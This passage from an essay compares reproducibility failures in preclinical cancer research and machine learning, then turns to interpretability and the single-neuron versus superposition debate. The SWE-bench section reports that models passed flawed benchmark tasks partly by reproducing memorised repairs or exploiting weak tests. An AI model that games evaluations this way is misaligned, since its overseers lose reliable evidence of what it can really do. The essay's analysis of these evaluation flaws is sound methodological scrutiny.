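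*Raise standards for preclinical cancer research* (Begley and Ellis, 2012) reported an even lower success rate at the biotechnology company Amgen, where Begley had been head of cancer research. Over about ten years, Amgen's scientists tried to confirm 53 "landmark" papers and succeeded with six, or 11 per cent. When they failed, they tried to contact the original authors, exchange materials and repeat the work under the authors' direction, occasionally in the authors' own laboratory.

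These figures do not measure how many papers were true as written. Amgen deliberately chose papers that reported something completely new, so their findings were probably less likely to be true to begin with. Its scientists also tested the findings in additional cell lines or animals, and counted a paper as "non-reproduced" if its findings were not robust enough to support a drug programme. An effect that was real in only one type of cell would have failed.

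A bigger weakness is that neither company named the studies. Kane and Kimmelman (2021), in *Is preclinical research in cancer biology reproducible enough?*, point out that the two reports didn't define reproducibility, identify the experiments or explain how the companies had repeated them, yet had gathered over 4,000 citations. Reuters reported in 2012 that some of the original authors had cooperated with Amgen only after its scientists agreed to keep contrary results confidential. Amgen published three failed replications in full in 2016, but the 47 papers remain unnamed, so other researchers don't know which ones to avoid.

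### 193 experiments planned, 50 completed

The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology set out in 2013 to do the same kind of test in public. Its organisers chose 193 experiments from 53 influential papers published between 2010 and 2012. They wrote up their plans as registered reports, which a journal accepts based on the question and methods before anyone knows the results. Then they hired commercial and university laboratories to do the work.

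*Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Denis and colleagues, 2021) describes why a team that planned to repeat 193 experiments completed only 50, from 23 papers. The data needed to calculate the size of the original effect were public for four of the 193 experiments, and for 68 per cent the team could not get them even after asking. No paper described its methods fully enough for the team to design a replication without help. The original authors were very or extremely helpful with 41 per cent of the experiments, but with 32 per cent they were no help at all or never replied. One group agreed to share a plasmid, a small ring of DNA, but the legal agreement was still unfinished after more than a year, so the team had to make its own.

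Once laboratory work began, 51 of the 76 experiments needed changes to the agreed plan, and the laboratories could make all the necessary changes in only 21 of those 51. In one case, mice did not develop the tumours that the rest of the experiment required. A replication took almost four years on average, from choosing the paper to publishing the result.

*Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Mathur and colleagues, 2021) compared the results of the 50 repeated experiments with the originals. The experiments covered 158 effects, because one experiment might measure both tumour size and survival. Among positive effects that the original papers had reported with numbers, the median size fell from 2.96 standard deviations to 0.43, a drop of 85 per cent. For comparison, psychologists had considered ego depletion a fairly large effect at 0.62.

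Of the 97 positive effects that the team could test for significance, 43 per cent were significant again in the same direction, compared with about 87 per cent expected if the original results had been accurate. Seven effects were significant in the opposite direction. The original results still carried some information, since 79 per cent of positive effects went in the same direction as before, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance.

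Only 3 of 25 positive effects in animals were significant again, compared with 39 of 72 in cells and other non-animal systems. Effects of both kinds shrank by a similar proportion, so Errington and colleagues attribute the difference to the smaller size of the original animal effects. The original animal experiments also lacked basic precautions or didn't report them. The papers didn't report blinding for any of the 15 experiments, so the person measuring a tumour may have known whether the mouse received the drug. They reported assigning animals to groups at random for only one experiment, and didn't report calculating in advance how many animals were needed for any.

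Kane and Kimmelman used the project to estimate the positive predictive value (PPV) of influential preclinical papers. They counted eight of the 17 fully published replications as successes, or 47 per cent. If all the abandoned replications count as failures, the figure falls to eight of 50, or 16 per cent. They treat this as a lower bound, reasoning that laboratories that doubted their own results may have been less willing to help. The 16 per cent figure is probably much too low, because an unfinished replication does not test the original claim.

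### Three laboratories for each experiment

The Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative took a random sample of Brazil's biomedical papers instead of the most famous ones. In *The Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative*, Amaral, Neves and colleagues (2019) planned to repeat 60 to 100 experiments in three laboratories each. They expected results in 2021, but the results appeared in April 2025. The organisers explain in an eLife interview, *Reproducibility*, that they chose experiments using three common methods: a cell survival test, a gene expression measurement, and a maze that measures anxiety in rodents.

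The laboratories did not know the original results or who had obtained them. Each had to fill the gaps in the published method on its own, because the organisers wanted to know how often a competent laboratory could repeat a finding from the article alone. A committee that hadn't seen the results then judged whether each replication was valid and rejected almost a third, leaving 97 replications of 47 experiments.

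Between 15 and 45 per cent of the experiments replicated, depending on the criterion. When the organisers pooled the laboratories' data for each experiment, 19 per cent of the experiments gave a significant effect in the original direction. The 45 per cent figure counts experiments whose original result fell within the range expected for a further replication. That range widens when laboratories disagree, so inconsistent results make this criterion easier to meet.

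Researchers in two other areas have reported similar trouble, according to Errington and colleagues. The ALS Therapy Development Institute, which studies the nerve disease ALS, retested more than 100 potential drugs in mice. The FORE-SCI programme repeated experiments on spinal cord injury.

| Who repeated the work | What they repeated | What held up |
|---|---|---|
| Bayer (2011) | Findings behind 67 projects | 20–25% fully |
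| Amgen (2012) | 53 landmark papers | 6 (11%) |
| ALS Therapy Development Institute | Over 100 potential drugs, in mice | None |
| FORE-SCI | 12 spinal injury studies | 2 clearly |
| Cancer biology project (2021) | 97 positive effects with numerical results | 42 significant in the same direction (43%) |
| Brazilian initiative (2025) | 47 experiments | 15–45%, depending on the criterion |

The percentages are not comparable, because the projects chose their studies and defined success differently. Even so, all of the projects had low success rates.

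### Skill, materials and second thoughts

A common objection is that laboratory work depends on unwritten know-how, which a hired laboratory may lack. The evidence for this is mixed. In the cancer project, replications did not consistently succeed more often when the original authors had shared materials or answered questions more helpfully, though with only 23 papers the analysis could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Inexperience is also a less likely explanation for Amgen's failures in cases where the original authors supervised the repeat. But the Brazilian laboratories often got conflicting results even though they were blinded and had no stake in the outcome, and the organisers concluded that the technical difficulty of the methods was probably part of the reason.

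Differences in materials can also matter, but people tend to notice them only after a replication fails. In one replication, which tested a type of drug on Ewing's sarcoma, a bone cancer, the team could not obtain all the original cell lines. Expert reviewers approved substitutes when they read the plan. When the effect was not significant, reviewers blamed the substitutes. They also criticised the timing of one experiment, although it matched the original study, and wanted the result labelled "inconclusive". Errington and colleagues refused because the new explanations were untested guesses.

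A finding that fails one replication may already have been reproduced elsewhere. Medical Xpress (2021) lists a mouse study of a potential prostate cancer drug among the findings that did not hold up. Erkki Ruoslahti, whose laboratory did the original work, maintained that several other laboratories had reproduced it. If so, the one failure should count for less, provided that laboratories that found no effect were just as likely to publish.

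A rough calculation shows how much a failed replication should lower confidence in a finding. Suppose the finding has an even chance of being true, and a replication has an 87 per cent chance of detecting it if it is. After one failure at the usual threshold, the probability that the finding is true drops to about 12 per cent. If there is also a 30 per cent chance that the laboratory can't get a delicate method to work and so finds nothing, the probability is about 29 per cent after one failure and about 14 per cent after a second, independent failure. Most of the cancer experiments had only one replication. Errington and colleagues say that they reached "definitive understanding of precisely zero of the original findings", and that they learned mainly about the literature as a whole.

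A company can give these objections less weight. If a drug works only in one laboratory or one batch of cells, it is unlikely to help patients, who differ from one another far more than batches of cells do.

### Why little changed

In 2021, a decade after the Bayer report, the eLife editors Rodgers and Collings wrote in *What have we learned?* that preclinical cancer research was still less reproducible than it should be. But researchers did not abandon it, and some of its findings were extremely valuable. In 1996 James Allison's laboratory showed that blocking a protein called CTLA-4 helped mice reject tumours, and a drug based on this idea won approval for advanced melanoma in 2011. Preclinical research is also a stage of drug development rather than a single theory, so no failed replication could discredit all of it the way large tests discredited ego depletion.

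Funders and journals introduced rules. Since 2016 the American research agency NIH has required most grant applicants to explain how they will make their experiments rigorous, for example through randomisation and blinding. This requirement affects what researchers promise, but it is harder to tell whether it has changed how they run their experiments. Evidence on journal checklists is not very encouraging. Malcolm Macleod and colleagues reported in 2019 that after Nature's publisher introduced one, the share of its animal papers that reported on all four of randomisation, blinding, sample size and excluded animals rose from zero to about one in six. In the same year, Kaitlyn Hair and colleagues published a trial in which the journal *PLOS ONE* required a checklist for a random selection of manuscripts. No accepted paper in either group fully complied with the checklist.

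Clinical trials can expose bad preclinical findings, but only late and unclearly. Researchers running cancer trials often have to wait to see how long patients survive, and the melanoma drug took 15 years to get from mice to approval. Kane and Kimmelman cite an estimate that as many as 19 in 20 cancer drugs that enter clinical development never reach the market. When a drug fails, the mouse result may have been false, or true of mice but not of people. The original researchers therefore rarely learn that they made a mistake, and by the time the drug fails they may have built careers on the finding.

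Universities give scientists little reason to find out sooner whether their results hold up. Hiring and grant committees reward striking papers with a tidy story, as Begley and Ellis complain, and other scientists cite such papers whether or not they can be confirmed. In the most prestigious journals, the papers Amgen couldn't confirm averaged 248 citations, compared with 231 for those it could. The comparison is crude, with only six confirmed papers, but it gives no sign that unconfirmed papers were cited less. Some of them had led to hundreds of further publications that built on the finding without testing it, and a few had led to clinical trials. The Brazilian organisers add that most academic laboratories have no experience of confirmatory work, which requires fixing the rules in advance and keeping to them. They suggest building specialised teams for it and letting most laboratories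 go on exploring.

Tolerating some false leads can be reasonable. Kane and Kimmelman compare preclinical research to a diagnostic test that selects ideas for clinical trials. Trials can weed out a false positive, though at great expense, but they can't recover an effective treatment that researchers dismissed too early. Stricter standards might therefore do more harm than good if they make researchers miss real effects. Randomisation and blinding are preferable to a stricter significance threshold because they remove bias without making real effects harder to detect.

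### Private tests and public knowledge

Bayer and Amgen tested findings that academics had cited without checking, because the companies could lose money if the findings were wrong. A company that relied on an interpretability tool to catch dangerous requests would have a similar motive. Google DeepMind's team was in roughly this position when it compared SAEs with simple probes. It published the disappointing results, so other researchers could examine them and reconsider their own plans. If the team had quietly stopped using SAEs, it would have saved itself effort but left others to repeat the mistake, as Amgen did with the 47 papers it couldn't confirm.

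AI companies also have commercial reasons for secrecy, and some control the materials outsiders would need to repeat their experiments. For example, Anthropic has not released the weights of the Claude model it used in its Golden Gate Bridge demonstration. Outsiders checking the work would have to use a different model. If they failed to reproduce the result, the change of model might be the cause, just as a substitute cell line might cause a failed replication in cancer research.

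## How has machine learning handled its own reproducibility failures?

Machine learning is a much closer comparison for interpretability than cancer research is. Many researchers work in both fields, which share conferences and software. Both fields also move at the same speed, and researchers often post results online before peer review. Bad habits in one, such as reporting only the best run, are therefore likely to turn up in the other.

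The main argument against comparing interpretability with the rest of machine learning is that they have different aims. A typical machine-learning paper proposes a method and claims it performs better than earlier ones. If it does, people can use it without knowing why it works. A typical interpretability paper offers an explanation, which is of little use if it is wrong.

Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, distinguish research on machine-learning methods from "ML-based science", which uses a model's performance as evidence for a scientific claim. Interpretability includes both. Designing a better sparse autoencoder (SAE) is methods research, while training a probe and citing its accuracy as evidence about a network is ML-based science. Both kinds of work have had serious corrections.

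### Lucky runs

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error from rewards. A number called the random seed determines the random choices in training, such as the network's starting weights. Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, trained the same algorithm ten times to make a simulated animal run, changing only the seed. They then compared the average of five runs with the average of the other five. The two sets of results looked as if they came from different algorithms, with a p-value of 0.0016.

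There are 126 ways to split ten runs into two groups of five, and a few will look extreme by chance. The experiment therefore shows that five seeds can mislead, but not how often they do. It was still alarming because every deep reinforcement learning paper that Henderson and colleagues reviewed had used five seeds or fewer, as *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) points out. Some researchers had also reported only their best runs.

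Henderson and colleagues also found that scores depended on which software implementation of an algorithm they used. Three published versions of one algorithm, run with the same settings, averaged 1,939, 834 and 205 on the running task. A researcher could make a new method look like a major advance by comparing it with the weakest version of an old one, perhaps without realising that better versions existed.

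### Old methods with proper tuning

Most methods have settings, called hyperparameters, that researchers choose before training. They tend to spend more time tuning their own method than the one they hope to outperform. Lucic, Kurach and colleagues removed this advantage when they compared generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network is trained to produce images and another to tell them from real ones. For *Are GANs Created Equal?* (2017), they tried 100 combinations of settings for each of seven types of GAN on each of four image datasets, then retrained the best version of each 50 times.

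With enough tuning, most of the GAN types reached similar scores, and a poor method could outperform a good one if given much more computing. The rankings also depended on the dataset. The type that produced the best faces produced the worst handwritten digits. Lucic and colleagues found no evidence that any type consistently outperformed one from the original GAN paper of 2014. In their results, however, a type called WGAN had a better average score than the 2014 type on all four datasets, though only barely on the digits. They used one network design and fairly simple images, and acknowledged that larger differences might appear in other conditions.

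Recommender systems, which suggest films or products, had a worse problem. In *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019) examined 18 deep-learning methods from leading conferences and could reproduce the results of only seven, even after asking the original researchers for missing code and data. Simple methods, such as recommending what similar users had liked, often outperformed six of those seven. On one dataset, a deep-learning method's top five suggestions included the right item 42 per cent of the time, while the five most popular items overall included it 54 per cent of the time. A larger follow-up, *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues, 2019), found that simple methods could outperform 11 of 12 reproducible deep-learning methods.

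Weak baselines spread from paper to paper. Once a deep-learning method had outperformed a badly tuned baseline, later researchers compared their own methods with the deep-learning method and left out the simple ones. The problem predates deep learning. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues cite a 2009 analysis of search engines in which Armstrong and colleagues concluded that a decade of reported improvements didn't "add up".

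*A Metric Learning Reality Check* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2020) examined research on metric learning, which trains a network to give similar images similar representations. Researchers often claimed that their methods more than doubled the accuracy of contrastive loss, a method from 2006. Many had copied the low scores for contrastive loss from a 2016 paper whose version of it used only a small part of the available information. Most researchers also chose their settings, or when to stop training, by checking accuracy on the test images, which is a form of circular analysis.

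Musgrave's team gave 13 methods the same network and amount of tuning, kept the test images out of the tuning, and averaged ten runs of each method. The table shows how often the image most similar to a test image belonged to the same category.

| Method | Year | Birds (%) | Cars (%) | Products (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network before metric learning | – | 51 | 47 | 51 |
| Contrastive loss | 2006 | 68 | 82 | 73 |
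| Triplet loss | 2006 | 64 | 79 | 73 |
| ProxyNCA | 2017 | 66 | 84 | 76 |
| CosFace | 2018 | 67 | 86 | 76 |
| FastAP | 2019 | 63 | 78 | 73 |
| SoftTriple | 2019 | 67 | 84 | 76 |

Metric learning works, and the best recent methods score a few points higher on the cars and products datasets. But on birds, the 2006 method scored highest of all 13. Musgrave and colleagues also tested networks with random weights as a null model. On the products dataset, these networks scored up to 81 out of 100 on a popular accuracy measure, because the measure is higher for datasets with many categories.

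They also drew a conclusion that applies directly to interpretability. Many papers had included a theory of why their new method worked better, but if the improvement did not exist, the theory could not explain it, however reasonable it sounded.

### Leakage in other sciences

Data leakage, in which information from the test data gets into a model's training, affects many sciences besides cancer research. In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) surveyed reviews from 17 fields and counted 294 affected papers. By May 2024 their online list, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields.

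These totals don't show how common leakage is, because they include only papers that somebody had checked and found faulty. The individual reviews give some idea, although they also counted other mistakes. In one medical review, 27 of 71 papers had problems, and in a radiology review, all 62 did.

Kapoor and Narayanan examined research on predicting civil wars. Several teams had reported that complex models far outperformed logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. All four papers that made this comparison had leakage. In one, according to *(Ir)Reproducible Machine Learning*, the researchers had filled gaps in the training and test data together, which let information pass between them. With the errors corrected, the complex models were not substantively better. Even a careful reviewer would have needed the code and data to find the errors, because none was visible in the text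 of the papers.

A probing study can have the same fault, for example if some sentences appear in both the training and test data.

### Mistakes in the tests

Researchers can avoid all these errors and still reach wrong conclusions if the test itself is faulty. SWE-bench Verified tests models on 500 software problems taken from real projects. A model reads the description of a fault and changes the code, and hidden tests show whether the repair works. Three engineers checked each problem before OpenAI released the benchmark in August 2024, and it became a standard way to report progress.

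OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that one of the company's models had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent. In 35.5 per cent, the tests accepted only a particular implementation. One test required a function named "get_annotation", which the description never mentioned. In 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for features that the description had left out. One problem's description covered a single fault, but its tests also covered two others that the original programmers had repaired at the same time.

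The flawed problems make up about 16 per cent of the benchmark. If no model could solve them fairly, the highest fair score would be about 84 per cent, and the best models had already reached 80.9 per cent. Models could also pass by remembering the answers. OpenAI found that models from three companies, including its own, could reproduce details of some of the original repairs, so the models must have seen those repairs in training.

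OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, in the same announcement. A post on the forum LessWrong, *swe bench pro is even worse*, objected the next day. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in July 2026, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. A review using AI agents judged 27.4 per cent of the 731 public tasks to be broken, and software engineers judged 34.1 per cent to be broken. Many had the same faults as tasks in the older benchmark, but some had tests so weak that an incomplete repair could pass.

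The best models had passed 80.3 per cent of these tasks. Even by the lower estimate of how many tasks were broken, only 72.6 per cent were sound, so the models must have passed some broken ones. The score alone can't show whether they benefited from weak tests, guessed the hidden requirements or remembered the answers. Experts needed several rounds of checking to discover that these tests of whether a program works were unreliable, and it is usually harder to test whether an explanation is correct.

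### Did the remedies work?

Researchers responded to the early corrections by sharing more code. In 2019, NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, introduced a reproducibility checklist and encouraged researchers to release the code for accepted papers. About three-quarters of accepted papers had code available that year, up from about half in 2018. Since 2018, organizers of reproducibility challenges have also invited volunteers, many of them students, to repeat published experiments.

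Shared code makes errors easier to find, as the research on civil wars shows, but only if somebody reads it. Shared code is also often incomplete. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues found that published code sometimes lacked the parts that prepared the data, tuned the method or measured its performance.

Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes getting similar results when repeating an experiment from reaching the same conclusion when the setup changes. Sharing code mainly helps with the first. *GzDRL* (2026), which introduces a robot simulator, reports that five training runs with the same seed gave matching results, but five with different seeds varied substantially. Researchers can therefore repeat a run exactly in the simulator, but its result may not be representative of runs with other seeds.

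Using more seeds would help, but researchers have been slow to do it. In 2021 Rishabh Agarwal and colleagues ran several algorithms 100 times each on a popular set of Atari games and found that the handful of runs in a typical paper could mislead readers about which algorithm was better. Large models make the problem worse, because a single training run can cost millions of dollars and few people can afford a second.

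The evidence for checklists is weaker. *REFORMS* is a checklist on which scientists who use machine learning describe their modelling steps and deal with leakage explicitly. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that a similar form would have exposed the leakage in all four papers on civil wars. That is plausible, but they already knew what the errors were. A fairer test would be whether authors who fill in the form make fewer mistakes. The trial of a checklist for animal research at *PLOS ONE* is a reason to doubt that they would.

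### Why the technology kept improving

Machine learning made enormous progress during the years when these papers appeared. One reason is that engineers can try a published method themselves, and will drop it if it doesn't improve their system. The methods that spread are the ones that work for many people on many problems. Nguyen argues that performance testing in AI takes the place of understanding, and that benchmarks help researchers refine the methods that do well and discard the rest.

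Held-out tests, which use examples kept out of training, have also proved more reliable than one might fear. By 2019 researchers had been competing on the same ImageNet photographs for years, and many suspected that their models had overfit to those photographs. Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected new photographs by the same procedure and tested the models on them. Accuracy dropped by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the ranking of the models hardly changed. The old scores had exaggerated how well the models would do on new images, but they were still a good guide to which models were better.

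This process works best when improvements are large. If a new method adds half a percentage point, an engineer can't easily tell the improvement from luck, and weak methods can survive for years. Metric learning and recommender systems both had long periods of reported progress with little real improvement. The process also fails when the test is wrong, because people then keep whatever methods score well on it.

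### Wrong explanations of methods that work

Performance tests are much better at catching bad methods than bad explanations. In 2015 Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy introduced batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training. They said it worked by keeping the inputs to each layer stable. It made networks train much faster, so almost everyone adopted it. In 2018 Shibani Santurkar and colleagues added noise to make the inputs unstable again, and the networks still trained about as well. The original explanation was probably wrong, but nobody had needed to correct it to use the method.

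Interpretability researchers are in a more difficult position because the explanation is often their main product. If someone labels a feature "deception" when it actually responds to descriptions of theatre, the network will run exactly as before. People would notice the error only if they used the label for something that requires it to be correct, such as monitoring a model for lies.

Practical uses therefore provide part of an equivalent test, and comparisons with simple baselines have already changed how researchers use SAEs. But a method can be useful even if the explanation behind it is wrong, as with the fact editing that Meng's team based on causal tracing.

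A stricter test is to check whether an explanation correctly predicts what the network will do with new inputs or after a specific change to its components. A wrong explanation can still pass if it makes the same predictions as the right one. Researchers can make the test harder by choosing cases where rival explanations predict different results, or by using networks whose mechanisms they already know. They have to set these tests themselves, whereas the developer of a new training method can expect other engineers to try it and find out whether it works.

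## Is the single neuron the right unit to study?

Before researchers can test an explanation of a network, they have to decide which parts it should describe. Interpretability researchers started with single neurons, moved to features spread across many neurons, and in late 2026 began to argue about whether to go back to single neurons. Neuroscientists have argued about a similar choice for decades.

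### Cells with a preferred stimulus

In the late 1950s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded the activity of single cells in the visual cortex of cats. They projected dots onto a screen from glass slides, and the cells barely responded. Then one cell fired vigorously as they pushed a slide into the projector, because the edge of the glass cast a faint moving line on the screen. They later showed that many cells in this area respond best to a line or edge at a particular angle, and less as the angle changes. Neuroscientists call this preference the cell's tuning.

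Horace Barlow turned such findings into a general theory in 1972. In his "neuron doctrine", he proposed that perception depends on a small number of active cells, each representing something roughly as complex as the meaning of a word. If he was right, neuroscientists could learn a lot about the brain by listing what each cell responds to.

The most famous evidence for this view came from people with epilepsy whose surgeons had implanted electrodes to locate the source of their seizures. In 2005, Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues reported a neuron that responded to various pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston but hardly at all to other faces, animals or buildings. Another neuron responded to pictures of Halle Berry and to her written name.

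But the team could show each patient only about a hundred pictures in a session. If a cell responds to 50 of the 10,000 things a person can recognise, a test with 100 pictures will usually find one or none of them. In 2008 Quian Quiroga and colleagues estimated that a typical cell of this kind would respond to between 50 and 150 things. The Aniston cell had also responded to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*.

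### Why mixtures can be useful

Cells in the prefrontal cortex, an area involved in planning and short-term memory, were harder to describe because many responded to combinations, such as a particular object during a particular task. In 2013 Mattia Rigotti and colleagues argued that this mixed selectivity is useful because it lets a simple readout solve problems that it could not solve using cells that each respond to only one feature.

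Suppose a monkey sees object A or B. Under the normal rule it should press a lever for A, and under the reverse rule it should press for B. One cell has activity x, which is 1 for A and 0 for B. Another has activity y, which is 1 under the reverse rule and 0 under the normal one. A readout computes the weighted sum ax + by and triggers a press if the sum is above a threshold t.

No choice of weights will work. The two situations that call for a press require a > t and b > t, so a + b > 2t. The readout must not trigger a press for B under the normal rule, where the total is 0, so t can't be negative. Therefore a + b is also above t, and the monkey will wrongly press for A under the reverse rule.

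A third cell solves the problem if its activity, z, is 1 only for A under the reverse rule. The readout can then use x + y − 2z, with a threshold of 0.5.

| Object and rule | x | y | z | x + y − 2z | Press? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, normal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| A, normal | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| B, reverse | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| A, reverse | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | No |

There are 16 ways to assign "press" or "don't press" to these four situations. A readout from the first two cells can produce 14 of them, and adding the third cell makes all 16 possible. The third cell helps only because it responds to the combination. A cell with activity x + y would add nothing, since the readout can already calculate that sum.

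Rigotti and colleagues looked for this kind of mixing in recordings from 237 prefrontal cells in monkeys doing a memory task. Even after they altered the data so that no cell's average activity differed between two versions of the task, they could tell from the cells' joint activity which version the monkey was doing. When the monkeys made mistakes, the joint activity still showed which objects they had seen, but it supported fewer of the possible readouts.

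Such results encouraged neuroscientists to analyse populations of cells together. Apostolos Georgopoulos and colleagues had already shown in 1986 that individual cells in the motor cortex are only loosely tuned to the direction of an arm movement, but that combining many of them predicts the direction well. The tuned cells that Hubel and Wiesel found can still be recorded, so population analysis did not refute their work. It also has not settled how the frontal cortex works. In 2019 Junya Hirokawa and colleagues found that cells in part of the rat's frontal cortex fell into a few distinct groups, several of which each represented a single variable in the animal's decision.

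### A chip whose workings are known

Neuroscientists rarely know the right answer in advance, so they can't easily tell whether their methods would find it. In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tried some of those methods on a 1970s microprocessor, a chip of about 3,500 transistors that engineers understand completely. They simulated the chip running three video games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, and treated each game as a behaviour.

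Jonas and Kording first disabled the chip's transistors one at a time, as a neuroscientist might study the effects of brain damage. Some transistors were essential for only one game. A transistor takes part in some basic operation, such as adding two numbers, and a particular game may happen to depend on that operation, so it would be wrong to call one a "*Donkey Kong* transistor". They also found transistors whose activity was strongly tuned to the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, though this revealed little about what those transistors did.

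The methods found real patterns, but none of them came close to explaining how the chip processes instructions. A chip is arguably a poor model of a brain, since engineers designed it and it has far less redundancy. Three games are also very few behaviours, and a transistor that seemed specific to *Donkey Kong* would probably have seemed less so if a hundred programs had been tested. But brain researchers also test few behaviours, and so do people who name an artificial neuron after looking at a few dozen texts.

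### From neurons to features

Early interpretability researchers had good reasons to study single neurons. A network applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, which makes neurons more natural units than arbitrary combinations of them. In *Zoom In* (2020), Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues studied InceptionV1, an image classifier Google built in 2014. They found neurons that responded to curves or to dogs' heads, and a car neuron that took input from neurons for windows, car bodies and wheels. They also found a neuron that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars, which became the standard example of a polysemantic neuron.

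In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed how such mixtures could arise. They trained very small networks to compress a list of features into fewer numbers and then recover the list. When the features were usually active, a network with room for two numbers kept only the two most important features. When the features were rarely active, it could store five, with some interference between them.

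The simplest case is two features, f₁ and f₂, stored in one number, h = f₁ − f₂. The network recovers them with ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. If only f₁ is active, at 0.8, then h is 0.8, so ReLU(h) correctly gives 0.8 for f₁ and ReLU(−h) correctly gives zero for f₂. If f₂ is also active, at 0.3, then h is 0.5 and both answers are wrong. But if each feature is independently active 1 per cent of the time, both are active in only one case in 10,000. Shi and colleagues note that the error of a ReLU readout becomes negligible as the features become rarer, while a linear readout always leaves at least half the variation in each feature unexplained.

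Elhage and colleagues warned that it was very unclear how far these results applied to real networks. Even so, superposition became the leading explanation for polysemantic neurons, and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) became the leading way to untangle them. In October 2026, the book-length *Agentic Large Language Models* still described moving beyond the single neuron as the field's consensus.

### Superposition is not mixed selectivity

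Elhage and colleagues point out that superposition is related to population codes in neuroscience. It is easy to confuse with mixed selectivity because both produce neurons that respond to several things, but mixed selectivity uses extra neurons. In the lever example, three cells represented two variables, and the third was useful because it responded to their combination. In superposition, several features share one neuron because there are too few neurons, and the network would do better if it could keep the features apart.

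Another difference is that superposition works only if the features that share neurons are seldom active together, whereas the lever-pressing readout works however often A appears under the reverse rule. To understand a network in superposition, researchers should separate its features, but separating the variables that a cell with mixed selectivity responds to would discard the combination that makes the cell useful.

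A polysemantic neuron is not proof of superposition. Shi and colleagues describe a case in which two neurons store two features, so there is no shortage of neurons. The features are at right angles to each other but at 45 degrees to the neurons, so both neurons respond to both features. Lecomte and colleagues showed that polysemantic neurons can also arise by accident during training.

### The case for going back to neurons

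In October 2026 Cammarata argued that he and his colleagues had misread the cat-and-car neuron. His employer, the interpretability company Goodfire, published his essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, on its website. He thinks the neuron responds to V-shapes, such as the pointed face of a cat or the front of a car seen at an angle. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* (2026), it also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, while round shapes inhibit it. On 30 October he revised the essay to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars.

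Cammarata also reinterpreted the circuit that *Zoom In* had presented as superposition. A car feature seemed to spread into a group of dog neurons, and the team assumed that later neurons recovered it. He now says that no later neuron reads that combination, and that as far as he knows nobody has published a second circuit of the same kind. This objection is more serious than the V-shape, because storing a feature in superposition is useless unless something can read it back.

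His experiments with InceptionV1 test the theory more directly. In the original network, he had found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer. He retrained it with newer design improvements, without changing its size or training data, and judged 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer easily interpretable. He then trained versions that differed 300-fold in size. If a shortage of neurons causes unrelated things to share them, neurons in the smaller versions should have responded to more unrelated things. Instead, they responded to broader categories. For example, one neuron responded to many kinds of car.

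Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron acquires related meanings one after another during training. One language-model neuron first responded to "iy", then to "diy", and then to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

His most quoted figures come from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model. Neurons in such models can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and he counts these two directions, or poles, separately. He estimates that about 90 per cent of poles have one main job and 7 per cent have two related jobs, while 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. Counting by pole makes the results look somewhat cleaner, because a neuron with a different job at each pole counts as two poles with one job each rather than one neuron with two jobs.

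A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), also appeared on Goodfire's website, in November. It studied a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, so its results don't test the 90 per cent figure. The researchers first switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations each time the model ran, which raised its prediction error (loss) by only 2.9 per cent. This shows that the model depends mostly on its strongest activations, although a small average increase can hide greater damage to particular abilities. It doesn't show that the strong activations have simple meanings.

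Tigges and colleagues tested what neurons mean by having AI agents experiment on them and describe them in words. A judge model that saw only a description could predict with 95 per cent accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage, but the comparison was with random text, which is an easy test. If a neuron responds to Colorado, the description "American places" would also do well against random text, and only passages about places like Utah or Texas would show that it is too broad.

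The simulation test was harder. Removing a neuron makes the model's predictions worse, and the team measured how much of that damage they could undo by substituting activations guessed from the neuron's description. In the range where the neuron was strongly active, they undid 73 per cent of the damage that could be undone. They also used the descriptions to write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

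Tigges and colleagues make a weaker claim than the title of Cammarata's essay. They say that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, and they attribute a few describable functions only to a neuron's "important" activations, roughly the highest and lowest 3 per cent.

### What counts as one meaning?

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave the best-known objections. He had helped produce the negative results on SAEs, so he was unlikely to be defending them out of loyalty. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026) reports that he called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thought that Cammarata's definition of a neuron with a single meaning was too loose and that several of the examples still looked polysemantic.

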